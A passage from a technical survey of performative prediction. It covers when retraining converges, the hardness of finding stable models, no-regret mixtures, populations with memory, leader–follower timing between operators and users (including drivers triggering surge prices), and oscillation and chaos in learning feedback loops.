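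If εβ/γ is below 1, both methods converge with suitable step sizes. Under greedy deployment, the mean squared error falls as 1/k after k updates, the usual rate for gradient steps on noisy data, but the population's response can weaken the pull towards the stable model from γ to γ − εβ. Lazy deployment approximates full retraining, and its error falls roughly as 1/k² if the learner collects about k² data points before the kth deployment. Ignoring constants, reducing the error to 0.0001 takes 10,000 deployments and 10,000 data points with greedy deployment, compared with about 100 deployments and 340,000 data points with lazy deployment.

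In simulations, greedy deployment did better when the population responded weakly, and lazy deployment did better when it responded strongly. One simulation used the running example with noise, a = 10 and positive gain. At κ = 0.9 the stable value is 100, far from the starting value of 10, and greedy deployment takes longer than lazy deployment to cover a distance that large.

A strongly negative gain can reverse the ranking of lazy and greedy deployment. At κ = −3, which neither guarantee covers, lazy deployment with plenty of data amounts to full refitting, so its swings grow. Without noise, greedy deployment with steps of 1/k and a = 4 gives 0, 4, −2, 2, 1, then stays at 1, the stable value.

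### Why finding a stable model can be hard

The operator may be able to find the stable model even if retraining does not converge. Hardt points out that two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate it if the response is linear and the data are free of noise. In the running example, each change in θ under full refitting is κ times the previous one, so the diverging sequence 0, 4, −8 gives κ = −12/4 = −3 and a = 4. The stable model is therefore 4/(1 + 3) = 1.

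Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a small margin. A comparable shortcut is therefore unlikely to exist in general.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, although finding it may take impossibly long. A standard illustration is a network of one-way paths that never branch or merge. Any path with a start must also have an end, but following it there may take more steps than any computer could carry out. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and at least as hard as every other problem in the class. The best-known example is computing a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies in which no player of a game can gain by changing only their own. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem,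 and an efficient way to find stable models would also give an efficient way to compute Nash equilibria.

Finding a stable model can be hard even when the loss is the squared error, the population's response is linear, and each parameter must lie between 0 and 1. The limits on the parameters create the difficulty, because without them the problem would only require solving a set of linear equations. Refitting sets any parameter that would leave its range to the nearest limit, and many parameters that affect one another in this way can encode a game.

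The ratio at which the problem becomes hard depends on the tolerance τ, which is roughly how much refitting could still reduce the loss. The problem is already hard at ratios of about 1 + 68τ, or about 1.07 when τ is 0.001. Anagnostides and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for ratios that exceed 1 by no more than about τ⁴. For nonlinear responses, they show that any method that learns about the population only by refitting may need a number of refits that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

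These results concern the worst case, and a particular population may be much easier. An operator could bring the ratio below 1 with a strong enough penalty, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the meaningful stable models. In the watch-time example, the penalty left predictions at half the actual watch time.

### Random mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both the hardness result and the lack of stable models by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. The operator picks a model from the mixture at random for each prediction, and people respond to the one picked. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the pooled data.

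A learner's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per round tends to zero whatever data arrive, even if an opponent chooses each data point after seeing the current model. Gradient descent with steps proportional to 1/√t has average regret of order 1/√T if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) with bounded gradients and the parameters have a limited range. If the loss is strongly convex with bounded gradients, refitting to all past data at every round has average regret of order (log T)/T.

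Farina and Perdomo proved that if a no-regret algorithm produces T models, an equal mixture of them is stable to within the algorithm's average regret, for every distribution map.

The proof compares the learner with an arbitrary rival model. It bounds how much higher the learner's loss is than the rival's, on average, on fresh data from the population's response to each of the learner's models. The learner saw only one data point from each response, which gives a noisy estimate of this gap. But the learner had fixed its model before the data point arrived, so the error in each estimate is zero on average, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Over T rounds these errors mostly cancel, and their average is typically of order 1/√T. The average gap on the data that arrived is by definition at most the average regret, so the average gap on fresh data is at most the average regret plus this averaged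 error.

The proof doesn't use any property of the population. The regret bound holds even against an opponent who tries to mislead the learner, so it also holds for a real population.

In the example that alternated for ever, suppose that the learner starts at θ = 0 and refits to all past outcomes, so that each new model is their average. The loop now runs as follows:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
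|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model θ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

From the third round on, every other model is exactly ½ and causes a 0, while the models in between are slightly below ½ and cause a 1. The models approach ½, but the outcomes keep alternating. Half of the pooled outcomes are 1, so the best single model for them is ½, with a loss of ¼. The mixture's average loss also tends to ¼, so the mixture is stable. A model of ½ deployed alone would not be stable, because every outcome would be 0 and the next refit would move the model to 0.

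The theorem also covers several learners that share a population, such as competing navigation apps. An earlier guarantee, by Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, required the squares of the learners' ratios εβ/γ to add up to less than 1, so four apps with a ratio of 0.5 each would not satisfy it. Farina and Perdomo require only that each learner use a no-regret algorithm.

### How much a stable mixture guarantees

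Farina and Perdomo's theorem guarantees less than they imply when they suggest that it helps to explain why common learning methods don't cause runaway feedback loops. For example, it doesn't cover refitting only to the newest data. In the threshold example, that method gives an equal mixture of 0 and 1, and every prediction in the mixture is wrong by 1. A constant prediction of a half would be wrong by only a half.

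Even with a no-regret algorithm, the individual models may never settle. Suppose that a model has two parameters, drawn as an arrow from the centre, and that people always respond with data at distance 1 from the centre, 60 degrees further round than the arrow. They might be following a fashion that stays ahead of the recommendations. If the learner averages all past data, the arrow's length approaches a half, but the arrow never stops turning. Each full turn takes about 38 times as many rounds as the one before. In the long run, the models' mean squared distance from the data is ¾, which no single model could have beaten in hindsight, so the mixture of models is stable even though the individual models keep changing.

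A runaway can also count as stable. If θ is limited to between 0 and 100 in the running example, with a = 4 and κ = 1.5, gradient steps carry it up to 100 and hold it there. The data are at 154, but no permitted value of θ fits them better than 100, so the model at θ = 100 is stable by definition.

Stability also doesn't guarantee good predictions. In the coin example, let μ = 0 and ε = 0.8, with θ between −½ and ½. Each refit multiplies θ by 0.8, so a model that starts at ½ moves to 0.4, then 0.32, and approaches 0. Its mean squared error rises from 0.10 to 0.154, then 0.189, and approaches 0.25. The limit is stable, but it is the worst model in the range because it makes the coin fair and so impossible to predict.

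When the population responds weakly, stable models must be close to optimal ones. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the loss is γ-strongly convex, every stable model is within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. But the bound loosens as the strength of the response, ε, grows, and mixtures are most needed when the response is strong.

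A mixture is also awkward to run, because the guarantee applies to a random draw from all past versions, so the operator would have to keep old models in service, including the poor early ones. In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of models with a method that repeatedly shrinks the region of parameters left to search. For d parameters and tolerance τ, it needs about d log(1/τ) deployments, ignoring smaller factors. With 100 parameters and a tolerance of one in a million, that is about 1,400, compared with roughly a million for the strongly convex methods above. They also prove that if εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the resulting models gives a single stable model. But d log(1/τ) deployments would be impractical for a neural network with billions of parameters, and its loss isn't convex in its parameters.

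### Populations with a memory

Loan applicants can't change their finances overnight, and some hear about a bank's new criteria later than others. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) therefore replaces the distribution map with a transition map. This map gives the next distribution of data from the current distribution and the current model, so deploying the same model twice may produce different data each time.

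Geometric decay and late groups are two simple kinds of memory. With geometric decay, a fixed share of the data reflects the current model in each round, and the rest stays as it was. In the running example, this share is the environment's update rate r. With late groups, the population consists of k equal groups, of which the first responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on.

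Brown and colleagues call a population ε-jointly sensitive if a one-unit change in either the current data or the model changes the next data by at most ε. If ε is below 1 and the model stays fixed, the data settle into a distribution that depends only on that model. If ε is 1 or more, the data can keep switching between two distributions even when the model is fixed.

To show that memory makes the condition for convergence stricter, they give an example in which the data are a single number x that follows

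x ← 1 + εx + εθ

With squared error, refitting sets θ to x, so the next x is 1 + 2εθ. Each change in the model is 2ε times the previous one, so retraining converges only if ε is below ½. Without memory, the limit on ε would be γ/β, which is 1 in this example.

The threshold is lower because memory increases the population's long-run response to the model, not because memory itself destabilises the loop. If θ stays fixed, x settles where x = 1 + εx + εθ, which gives x = (1 + εθ)/(1 − ε). The long-run gain is therefore ε/(1 − ε). The population responds to the model directly with strength ε, and its memory carries part of that response into each later round. The gain is 1 at ε = ½, the same boundary as before. At ε = 0.4 the gain is 0.67 and retraining converges to θ = 5, while at ε = 0.6 it is 1.5 and retraining diverges.

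The same holds for the general theorem of Brown and colleagues. They prove that retraining every round converges if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, which rearranges to ε/(1 − ε) < γ/β. This is the condition of Perdomo and colleagues with the long-run sensitivity, ε/(1 − ε), in place of ε.

Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to populations with any kind of memory. A no-regret algorithm then produces a sequence of models whose average loss is almost as low as that of the best fixed model on the same data, but a different model might have led to different data. If the first few models drove away every user whose behaviour was predictable, all models would do equally badly on the users who remained, and the sequence would still count as stable.

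### Retraining every round or waiting

An operator could avoid the complications of memory by waiting for the population to settle before each refit. Brown and colleagues prove that this also converges, under a somewhat stricter condition. Their bound on the number of rounds needed to bring the error down to δ is of order log²(1/δ) for waiting, compared with log(1/δ) for retraining every round.

They also compared the two approaches in the loan simulator with three groups that respond in turn. At ε = 1 and ε = 25, waiting three rounds between refits required fewer refits, but retraining every round took less time at every setting they tried. At ε = 25, the group that responded first received 2.37% more favourable predictions over the first ten rounds than the group that responded last. Waiting reduced this advantage only to 2.09%.

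The running example gives a similar result when the gain is positive, but not when it is negative and the population pushes back. The table shows how many full refits it takes to cut the error a thousandfold.

| Population | Refit every round | Refit every third round |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual response, κ = 0.67, r = 0.6 | 31 refits in 31 rounds | 19 refits in 57 rounds |
| Three late groups, κ = 0.5 | about 21 refits in 21 rounds | 10 refits in 30 rounds |
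| Gradual response, κ = −3, r = 0.4 | 14 refits in 14 rounds | diverges |

In the last row, retraining every round works because a slow response limits overshoot. Waiting one more round between refits lets the population cover 64% of the distance to its settled response instead of 40%. This changes the error's multiplier from −0.6 to −1.56, so the swings grow. The theorems of Brown and colleagues don't apply to this population, because a one-unit change in the model moves the next data by 1.2 units, and the theorems require this shift to be less than 1.

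## Who leads when the model and the people adapt at different speeds

So far, we have assumed that people respond to the model by a fixed rule, even if slowly or late. Under that assumption, the running example with separated timescales ended at the same fixed point whichever side adapted faster. Relative speed matters more if people choose their responses to get what they want and learn from the results, because the slower side can then learn to anticipate how the faster side will respond.

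### Leaders and followers

In a two-player Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a move, and the follower sees it before choosing a best response, the reply that serves the follower best. A good leader therefore picks the move that works out best after the follower has responded.

Strategic classification studies people who change their data to get a better decision, such as loan applicants who open extra credit card accounts to raise their credit scores. It usually treats the model's operator as the leader, in which case the operator's best move is the performatively optimal model.

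Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order of play depends on relative speed. They assume that people revise their behaviour on a fixed schedule, while the operator can choose to update faster or slower than they do. The faster side has time to reach its best response before the slower side moves again, so the results the slower side sees from each move already include the other side's reaction. If the slower side learns from these results, it settles on the move that is best given that reaction, which is the leader's move.

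In the spam example, when a filter stays in place for months, senders do best to write whatever gets past it. But if the filter retrains every couple of hours and senders change their messages once a week, the clicks they get that week depend mostly on the retrained filter. They then do best to write messages that lead it to retrain in their favour.

Zrnic and colleagues call an operator proactive if it leads by updating more slowly than people do, and reactive if it follows by updating faster.

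### The two convergence results

Both results divide time into epochs. In each epoch the slower side moves once and the faster side then makes τ updates.

A proactive operator doesn't know how people will respond, so it deploys a slightly altered model, waits for people to adapt, measures the loss, and uses the result to decide how to adjust the parameters. The theorem assumes that the loss after people's best response is convex in the model's parameters, that losses are bounded and change smoothly enough, and that people's average regret within an epoch tends to zero as τ grows. For large τ, the operator's average loss over T epochs exceeds the leader's optimum by at most a constant times √d/T^(1/4), where d is the number of parameters. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many epochs. If people improve their responses by gradient descent and their objective is curved enough, a fixed number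 of updates per epoch is sufficient.

The theorem for a reactive operator assumes that, between people's moves, the operator's updates converge to the best fit. It also assumes that people adjust continuously to what they have seen and that their average regret tends to zero. As τ and then T go to infinity, both sides' average losses approach those of the game that people lead, but the theorem gives no rate for this convergence.

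A slow operator leads only if it also learns how its own changes affect people's responses. If it only refits to the latest data, it will at best reach a performatively stable model. *Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2026) analyses a method in which both players learn by probing, which means making small oscillating changes to their moves. Even with two players, the method requires four separate speeds, from fastest to slowest: the follower's probing, the follower's adjustment, the leader's probing and the leader's adjustment.

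### Why both sides can prefer that people lead

Zrnic and colleagues show with a linear regression that an operator can gain by following. In the simplest case, each person has one feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome equals the feature. People want high predictions and can shift their feature by up to 2 without changing the outcome. The model predicts θ times the shifted feature, and its loss is half the squared error. If everyone shifts by μ, the average prediction is θμ and the operator's loss is

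½(1 − θ)² + ½μ²θ²

If the operator leads, people respond to any positive θ by shifting the full 2, so the operator's best choice is θ = 0.2. If people lead by choosing a shift μ, the operator fits θ = 1/(1 + μ²) to it. The average prediction is then μ/(1 + μ²), which is highest at μ = 1.

| Leader | Shift μ | Weight θ | Average prediction | Operator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
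| People | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the operator leads, people respond to a fixed model. A larger shift then always raises their predictions, so they use their whole budget of 2 whatever positive weight the operator gives the feature. The operator can protect itself only by making that weight small. When people lead, they learn that shifting beyond 1 reduces the weight so much that their predictions fall. So they shift less, which keeps the feature more informative and lowers the operator's loss too. If the budget is 1 or less, people use all of it whoever leads, and the outcomes are the same.

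The example depends on the model having no intercept (a constant added to every prediction). With an intercept, the operator could subtract the common shift and predict perfectly, and people would gain nothing by shifting.

In a second example, the operator uses logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a person belongs in the positive class. Only people who belong in the negative class shift their features, so a constant can't undo the shift. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side is ever worse off when people lead. For any given model, the shift people like best is the worst one for the operator. An operator that leads therefore faces that shift, while one that follows can fit its model to the shift people have already made. People lose nothing by leading, because they could make the same shift they would have made as followers, and the operator would respond with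 the same model.

Zrnic and colleagues also simulated logistic regression on 100 data points for 50,000 epochs, with 200 fast updates per epoch. With a limit of 2 on how far people could shift, both sides did better when people led if 10% or 50% of people were genuinely positive. The advantage disappeared when 90% were genuinely positive, which left few people with a reason to shift, and when the limit was 1. In a second set of runs, with 100 fast updates per epoch, people faced a penalty for shifting instead of a fixed limit. The advantage shrank as the penalty and the share of genuine positives rose, and disappeared when both were at their highest.

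In these runs, the slower side learned by trying small random changes, once per epoch. Spammers who adapted weekly would need about 960 years to make 50,000 such trials.

### Drivers who trigger surge prices

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft add a surge fee when too few drivers are available. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported in *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* that drivers were exploiting this at the airport. Between 120 and 150 drivers would wait in the same parking lot, and several times a night they all switched off their apps for a minute or two, then came back online to take the higher fare. Lyft threatened to deactivate drivers who tampered with prices, as Youn (2019) reported in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*.

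Zrnic and colleagues cite an earlier account of such log-offs as an example of people leading a fast algorithm. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) works out when logging off pays. In its simplest model, two drivers compete for between one and two customers on average, and the surge fee is proportional to the shortage of drivers. A driver who stays online while the other is offline is certain to get a customer. The table gives a driver's expected earnings for a base fare of $10.

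| Average customers | Maximum surge fee | Both online | Offline alone | Online alone | Both offline | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $5 | $6.00 | $2.17 | $10.83 | $9.00 | both online |
| 1.5 | $10 | $7.50 | $6.67 | $13.33 | $15.00 | both online or both offline |
| 1.8 | $10 | $9.00 | $11.56 | $14.44 | $18.00 | both offline |

In the first row, the drivers would earn more if both logged off, but each does better by staying online. In the second, logging off pays only if the other driver does it too, so the outcome depends on trust. In the third, logging off pays whatever the other driver does.

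Schröder and colleagues also recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates on 137 routes in 59 urban areas. At Reagan National they found repeated evening surges with no apparent relation to the number of seats on arriving planes. Six other locations, in cities including Warsaw, Montreal and Chicago, showed similar patterns. The data don't show which drivers were online, so they can't confirm that drivers caused the surges in those places. After the first reports, Uber had capped the surge fee at Reagan National, but the surges continued, all reaching the same height. If high fares deter many riders, a cap may even encourage drivers to log off, because it limits how many customers they risk losing.

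The drivers chose their move for the reaction it would trigger, as the theory predicts for people facing a fast operator. But Uber's cap and Lyft's threat suggest that the companies did not benefit from following. The drivers also profited from a lag, because they had to accept a customer before the fare responded to their return. An instant response would have removed the surge as soon as they came back online.

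### When the speeds are similar

The convergence results apply when the faster side has time to finish reacting. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) analyse smaller differences in speed between two competing shops. If one shop can change its price k times as often as the other, the slower shop's new price competes with the rival's existing price for 1/k of the time before the slower shop can change its price again, and with the rival's reaction for the rest. Brown and MacKay prove that the resulting prices lie between those of simultaneous play and those of a game in which the slower shop leads.

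The same reasoning applies to the regression example. Suppose that a reactive operator refits k times for each move people make, and that people look only as far as their next move. They then choose μ to maximise

(1/k)θμ + (1 − 1/k)μ/(1 + μ²)

where θ is the weight in place when they move. In equilibrium, θ is also the best fit to the shift they choose.

| Refits per move by people | Shift μ | Average prediction | Operator's loss |
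|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| very many | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

An operator gains nothing by adapting only twice as fast as its users, but gets most of the benefit by adapting ten times as fast.

Brown and MacKay studied the prices of allergy drugs at five large online retailers. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily and two weekly. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more. This fits their theory that slow retailers set high prices and fast ones undercut them, although differences in the retailers' customers could also contribute.

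### When people don't look ahead or act together

The theorem for reactive operators assumes that people do almost as well as they would with the best fixed move, counting how the operator would have reacted to that move. This is stronger than the no-regret condition for learners in the last section, which compared models on the same data, and it assumes much of what the theorem is meant to prove. In the regression example, people who consider only the current model always shift by 2, so even a very fast operator ends up with a loss of 0.4.

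The theory also treats the whole population as a single player. Suppose instead that two equal groups each anticipate the operator's refit but decide separately. If one group shifts by μ, the other's best reply is √(2 + μ²), up to the limit of 2, because it gets the full benefit of its own shift while the drop in weight affects both groups. Starting from a shift of 1, the best replies rise to 1.73 and then to 2. Both groups end with an average prediction of 0.4 and the operator with a loss of 0.4, as if the operator had led.

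Drivers in one parking lot can coordinate easily, but larger groups need more organisation. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) describes how fans of pop idols organise. Most fans won't put in much time, so a core group works out how a platform's algorithm behaves, writes tutorials and automates some of the steps. A large group also needs to predict what its campaign will achieve. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) develops methods for estimating this from data that members can observe.

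People who look further ahead may mislead a proactive operator now to get a better model later. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) notes that auction designers often limit such manipulation by learning in batches or after a delay. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) shows that a leader can still gain by learning about a fully strategic follower in repeated games where the follower has private information.

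### Choosing how fast to move

In Zrnic and colleagues' model, only the operator can choose its speed. If people can choose theirs too and both sides want to lead, each may try to be slower than the other, and they may never interact. In Brown and MacKay's model, shops that choose their speeds end up with different ones, because each gains by being either faster or slower than its rival.

Faster updating can also hurt the operator. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models many banks and loan applicants, who all tend to copy whichever strategy currently has the highest payoff. Banks set either moderate or strict standards. Creditworthy applicants can pay to strengthen their applications, and the others can fake theirs. Only strict banks require the stronger applications and detect the fakes. In one setting, 85% of applicants are creditworthy,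 and a bank gains 20 from a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one.

Couto and colleagues found that 30% of starting points led to moderate banks and widespread faking when banks and applicants adapted equally fast, and 52% did when banks adapted five times as fast as applicants. Banks earn 9.5 per applicant in that outcome, compared with 17 in the alternative, where all banks are strict. Fast banks can all become moderate before creditworthy applicants strengthen their applications, and those applicants then have no reason to. Couto and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Zrnic and colleagues' because the banks in their model compete. Another likely reason is that nobody in the model anticipates how others will react.

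A fast operator can still lead if it commits in advance to how it will react. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), Brown and MacKay give an example in which two shops would each charge 1 if they set prices simultaneously. If one shop is much faster, it follows and charges 1.05, while its rival charges 1.14. If the fast shop also commits to undercutting its rival whenever the rival departs from a target price, the prices rise to 1.93 and 2.15. The commitment raises the fast shop's profit from 0.82 to 1.21.

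In the regression example, suppose a fast operator promises a weight of 1 if people shift by exactly 0.5, and a refit if they shift by any other amount. People can't do better than shifting by 0.5, because their average prediction is then 0.5, the most they could get by leading. The operator's loss falls to 0.125, half of what it is when people lead. But the promise has to be credible, because once people have shifted by 0.5, the operator could reduce its loss further by refitting to a weight of 0.8.

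## When the loop oscillates or becomes chaotic

A model and its users can swing back and forth for at least four reasons: they react at similar speeds, the model promotes something until users tire of it, its data arrive late, or its updates are too large. Slowing the model's learning enough stops the swings in all four cases, but it also delays the model's response to outside events. It is therefore worth looking for the cause, which may have a remedy that delays the response less.

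### Similar speeds

Suppose that both sides of the running example change in many small steps, so that

dθ/dt = η(x − θ)

dx/dt = r(a + κθ − x)

The distance e of θ from its fixed point then follows the equation of a weight on a spring:

d²e/dt² + (η + r)de/dt + ηr(1 − κ)e = 0

The middle term acts as friction and the last term as the pull of the spring. The weight swings if (η + r)² is less than 4ηr(1 − κ), which rearranges to

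(η − r)² < −4ηrκ

The left side is never negative, so oscillations require a negative gain. They also require the two rates to be similar, within a factor of about 14 of each other at κ = −3 (as mentioned earlier), about 6 at κ = −1, and 1.9 at κ = −0.1. If one side is much faster, it has already returned to its fixed point by the time the slower side reaches its own. If the speeds are similar, the first side is still returning at that time and carries the other past its fixed point.

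Because the friction is always positive, these swings die out. With κ = −3 and equal rates, each swing goes 16% as far as the one before. At κ = −100 it goes 73% as far, so the loop swings more times before it settles. Frequent outside shocks can keep restarting the swings, which may then look like a permanent, irregular cycle.

### Fatigue

Swings can sustain themselves if the learner reinforces its own choices and a slower force builds up against them. Let θ be how far a platform's exposure of some genre is above its usual level, and let x be how tired of it users are compared with usual:

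dθ/dt = η(θ − 3x)

dx/dt = r(θ − 2x)

More exposure brings more clicks, which lead the platform to show the genre more. Exposure also builds fatigue, which reduces clicks and fades at rate 2r once exposure returns to normal. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) cites evidence that users who receive highly personalised recommendations quickly grow bored of similar content, and notes that this creates negative feedback.

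If the platform held exposure at θ, fatigue would settle at θ/2. Exposure would then change at the rate η(θ − 1.5θ), which is negative when θ is positive, so fatigue is strong enough to bring exposure back to normal. But it also has to build up fast enough. Swings in this loop grow or shrink at the rate (η − 2r)/2, so the loop settles only if η < 2r, which means that exposure without fatigue would take longer to double than fatigue takes to halve.

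Here the learner has to update slowly because it reinforces itself, unlike in the earlier scam example, where the environment reinforced itself and the filter had to be fast enough to contain it.

A bifurcation is a qualitative change in a system's behaviour when a parameter crosses a threshold. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) finds one in a simulated recommender as it relies more on what it already knows about a user and explores less. The fatigue loop goes through a Hopf bifurcation at η = 2r, in which a steady state gives way to an oscillation. Disturbances cause slow swings that die out just below the threshold and grow just above it.

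### Slow movement and sudden jumps

Exposure can't grow without limit, because a feed has only so much space. Subtracting θ³ adds such a limit:

dθ/dt = η(θ − θ³ − 3x)

Above the threshold, the swings grow to a fixed size and repeat. They are small and smooth at first, but if the learner is much faster than its users, the swings turn into a relaxation oscillation, in which long periods of slow movement alternate with sudden jumps.

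A fast learner keeps θ − θ³ close to 3x. Suppose exposure θ is high and users are rested. As fatigue x rises from −0.13 to 0.13, exposure falls slowly from 1.15 to 0.58, where θ − θ³ reaches 0.385, its maximum for positive θ. If fatigue rises any further, no positive exposure can balance it, so exposure collapses to −1.15 and the genre almost vanishes from the feed. Users then recover until exposure jumps back up.

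This can happen because the fast side has two stable responses to the same level of fatigue, which violates a condition of Borkar's theorem. Separating the timescales therefore doesn't prevent the cycle, and the separation makes the jumps sharper if the learner is the faster side. The slow side sets the period. If fatigue halves in a week without exposure, the period is about 13 weeks just above the threshold and approaches 12 days when the learner is very fast.

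### Delay

Now let θ be the learner's distance from its fixed point, and suppose that each correction responds to where the learner was a time T ago:

dθ/dt = −kθ(t − T)

Without the delay, θ would shrink steadily at rate k. With it, swings stop dying out at the point where a steady swing, θ = sin(ωt), solves the equation. This happens only if the delay is a quarter of a cycle and ω = k, which gives kT = π/2. The correction is then strongest just as θ passes the fixed point, so it pushes θ out the other side. The loop settles only if kT is less than π/2, or about 1.57, and it settles without swinging if kT is at most about 0.37.

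Suppose a spam filter learns from a log of its errors that is T hours old. If senders react at once, k is η(1 − κ). With κ = −3 and η = 0.1 per hour, the loop is stable only if the log is less than 3.9 hours old. If senders' reactions arrive late but the filter compares them with its current weight, the limit on the delay rises to about 6.8 hours.

A delay in users' reactions can't destabilize the loop when the gain is between −1 and 1, but a delay in the learner's own records can. A filter that learns from old errors can overshoot even if it has no effect on senders (κ = 0). In that case, with η = 0.1 per hour, its swings grow once the log is more than 15.7 hours old.

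### Steps that are too large

A learner that updates in separate steps can overshoot even with no delay, as the running example does when η(1 − κ) exceeds 2. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) finds the same limit in a model where a user's interest in an item changes each round by k times its current level, plus a constant. Interest stays bounded when k is between −2 and 0, but its swings grow exponentially when k is below −2.

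In practice something limits the swings, as in the earlier example where retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, show what can happen instead. In their simplest model, a large number of commuters choose between two roads whose travel costs are proportional to their traffic. Each day commuters become less likely to take a road the more it cost the day before. If x is the share on the first road, then

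x ← x / (x + (1 − x)exp(a(x − b)))

Here b is the share at which both roads take equally long, and a is proportional to the amount of traffic and increases with the commuters' learning rate. Near b, each update multiplies the error x − b by 1 − ab(1 − b), so values of x near b move away from it once a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)).

If the roads are identical, this happens at a = 8, and traffic on each road then alternates between two values. At a = 10, the first road carries about 14% of commuters one day and 86% the next, and the average travel cost is 50% above the minimum. As a increases further, nearly everyone takes one road one day and the other road the next, and the average travel cost approaches twice the minimum.

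If the roads differ, the pattern first repeats every two days, then every four, and eventually becomes chaotic. Chotibut and colleagues use the Li–Yorke definition of chaos, which requires an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close again and again, but always separate afterward. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) proves a similar result for a broader family of learning rules.

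Farina and Perdomo's theorem on stable mixtures doesn't cover these commuters, because it requires average regret to vanish. Chotibut and colleagues prove that with a constant learning rate, average regret instead approaches the amount of traffic times the mean squared distance of x from b. Shrinking the learning rate eventually removes the regret, but the chaos can last a very long time first, and may never end if traffic keeps growing.

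### Several learners with one population

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, show that learners which share a population can become chaotic in the same way. Their example is a group of hedge funds that all predict the same price and move it by trading on their predictions. Each fund i predicts the outcome y as a weighted average of some features z, with weights θᵢ that are at least zero and sum to one. The outcome follows

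y = (θ₀ − λ₁θ₁ − … − λₙθₙ)·z + noise

where θ₀ describes how y would depend on the features without the funds, and λᵢ > 0 is the influence of fund i. The minus signs mean that the outcome moves against the predictions. After each round, every fund multiplies each weight by exp(−η × gradient) and rescales the weights to sum to one.

If no feature is redundant, the funds have exactly one stable set of models, which is also optimal for their combined loss. Piliouras and Yu prove that the funds converge to these models if all learning rates are small enough and not too unequal, and if every weight starts above zero. They also assume two technical conditions on the fixed points. The theorem shows that a safe learning rate exists, but doesn't give its value.

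The theorem on chaos instead keeps the learning rate fixed and increases the funds' total influence L, the sum of all the λᵢ. It assumes that there are two features, not too strongly correlated, and that all funds share the same learning rate. If all funds start from the same model, their models remain identical, and the weight p on the first feature follows the commuters' equation with a proportional to η(1 + L). In the proof, the stable weight is below a half. If p starts slightly below the stable weight, it jumps close to 1 and then falls close to 0, where it recovers so slowly that three rounds after the start it is still below its initial value. Such a path implies that the equation has a cycle of length three, and Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that such a cycle implies chaos. The argument excludes the symmetric case, in which the stable weight tends to a half as L grows.

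Total influence L plays the same role as −κ in the running example. Piliouras and Yu simulated a case with a stable weight of 0.7. Near that weight, each update multiplies the error by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), so the loop settles only if η(1 + L) is below about 0.48.

| Total influence L | Rate η | Multiplier near 0.7 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.001 | 0.94 | settles |
| 1.4 | 0.05 | 0.50 | settles |
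| 14 | 0.05 | −2.15 | chaotic |

In the last row, a run that starts at p = 0.2 moves to 0.998, then 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96 and 0.34. Another run that starts at 0.201 stays within 0.02 of it for 12 updates, but after 19 updates the two runs are at 0.30 and 0.56. The chaos persisted when Piliouras and Yu estimated the gradients from small samples.

The group can therefore be unstable even when each learner updates slowly. If every fund has influence 0.5 and η = 0.05, a group of 17 funds settles but a group of 18 doesn't. With many more funds, no single fund can restore stability by slowing its own updates, because the others already exceed the limit.

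The assumption that all funds start from the same model may matter less than it seems. The funds fit the same data, and in the simulated case with η = 0.05 the differences between their models shrink at every update. A more serious limitation is that Li–Yorke chaos doesn't guarantee irregular behaviour from a typical starting point. The chaotic set can be so small that almost every path ends in a regular cycle.

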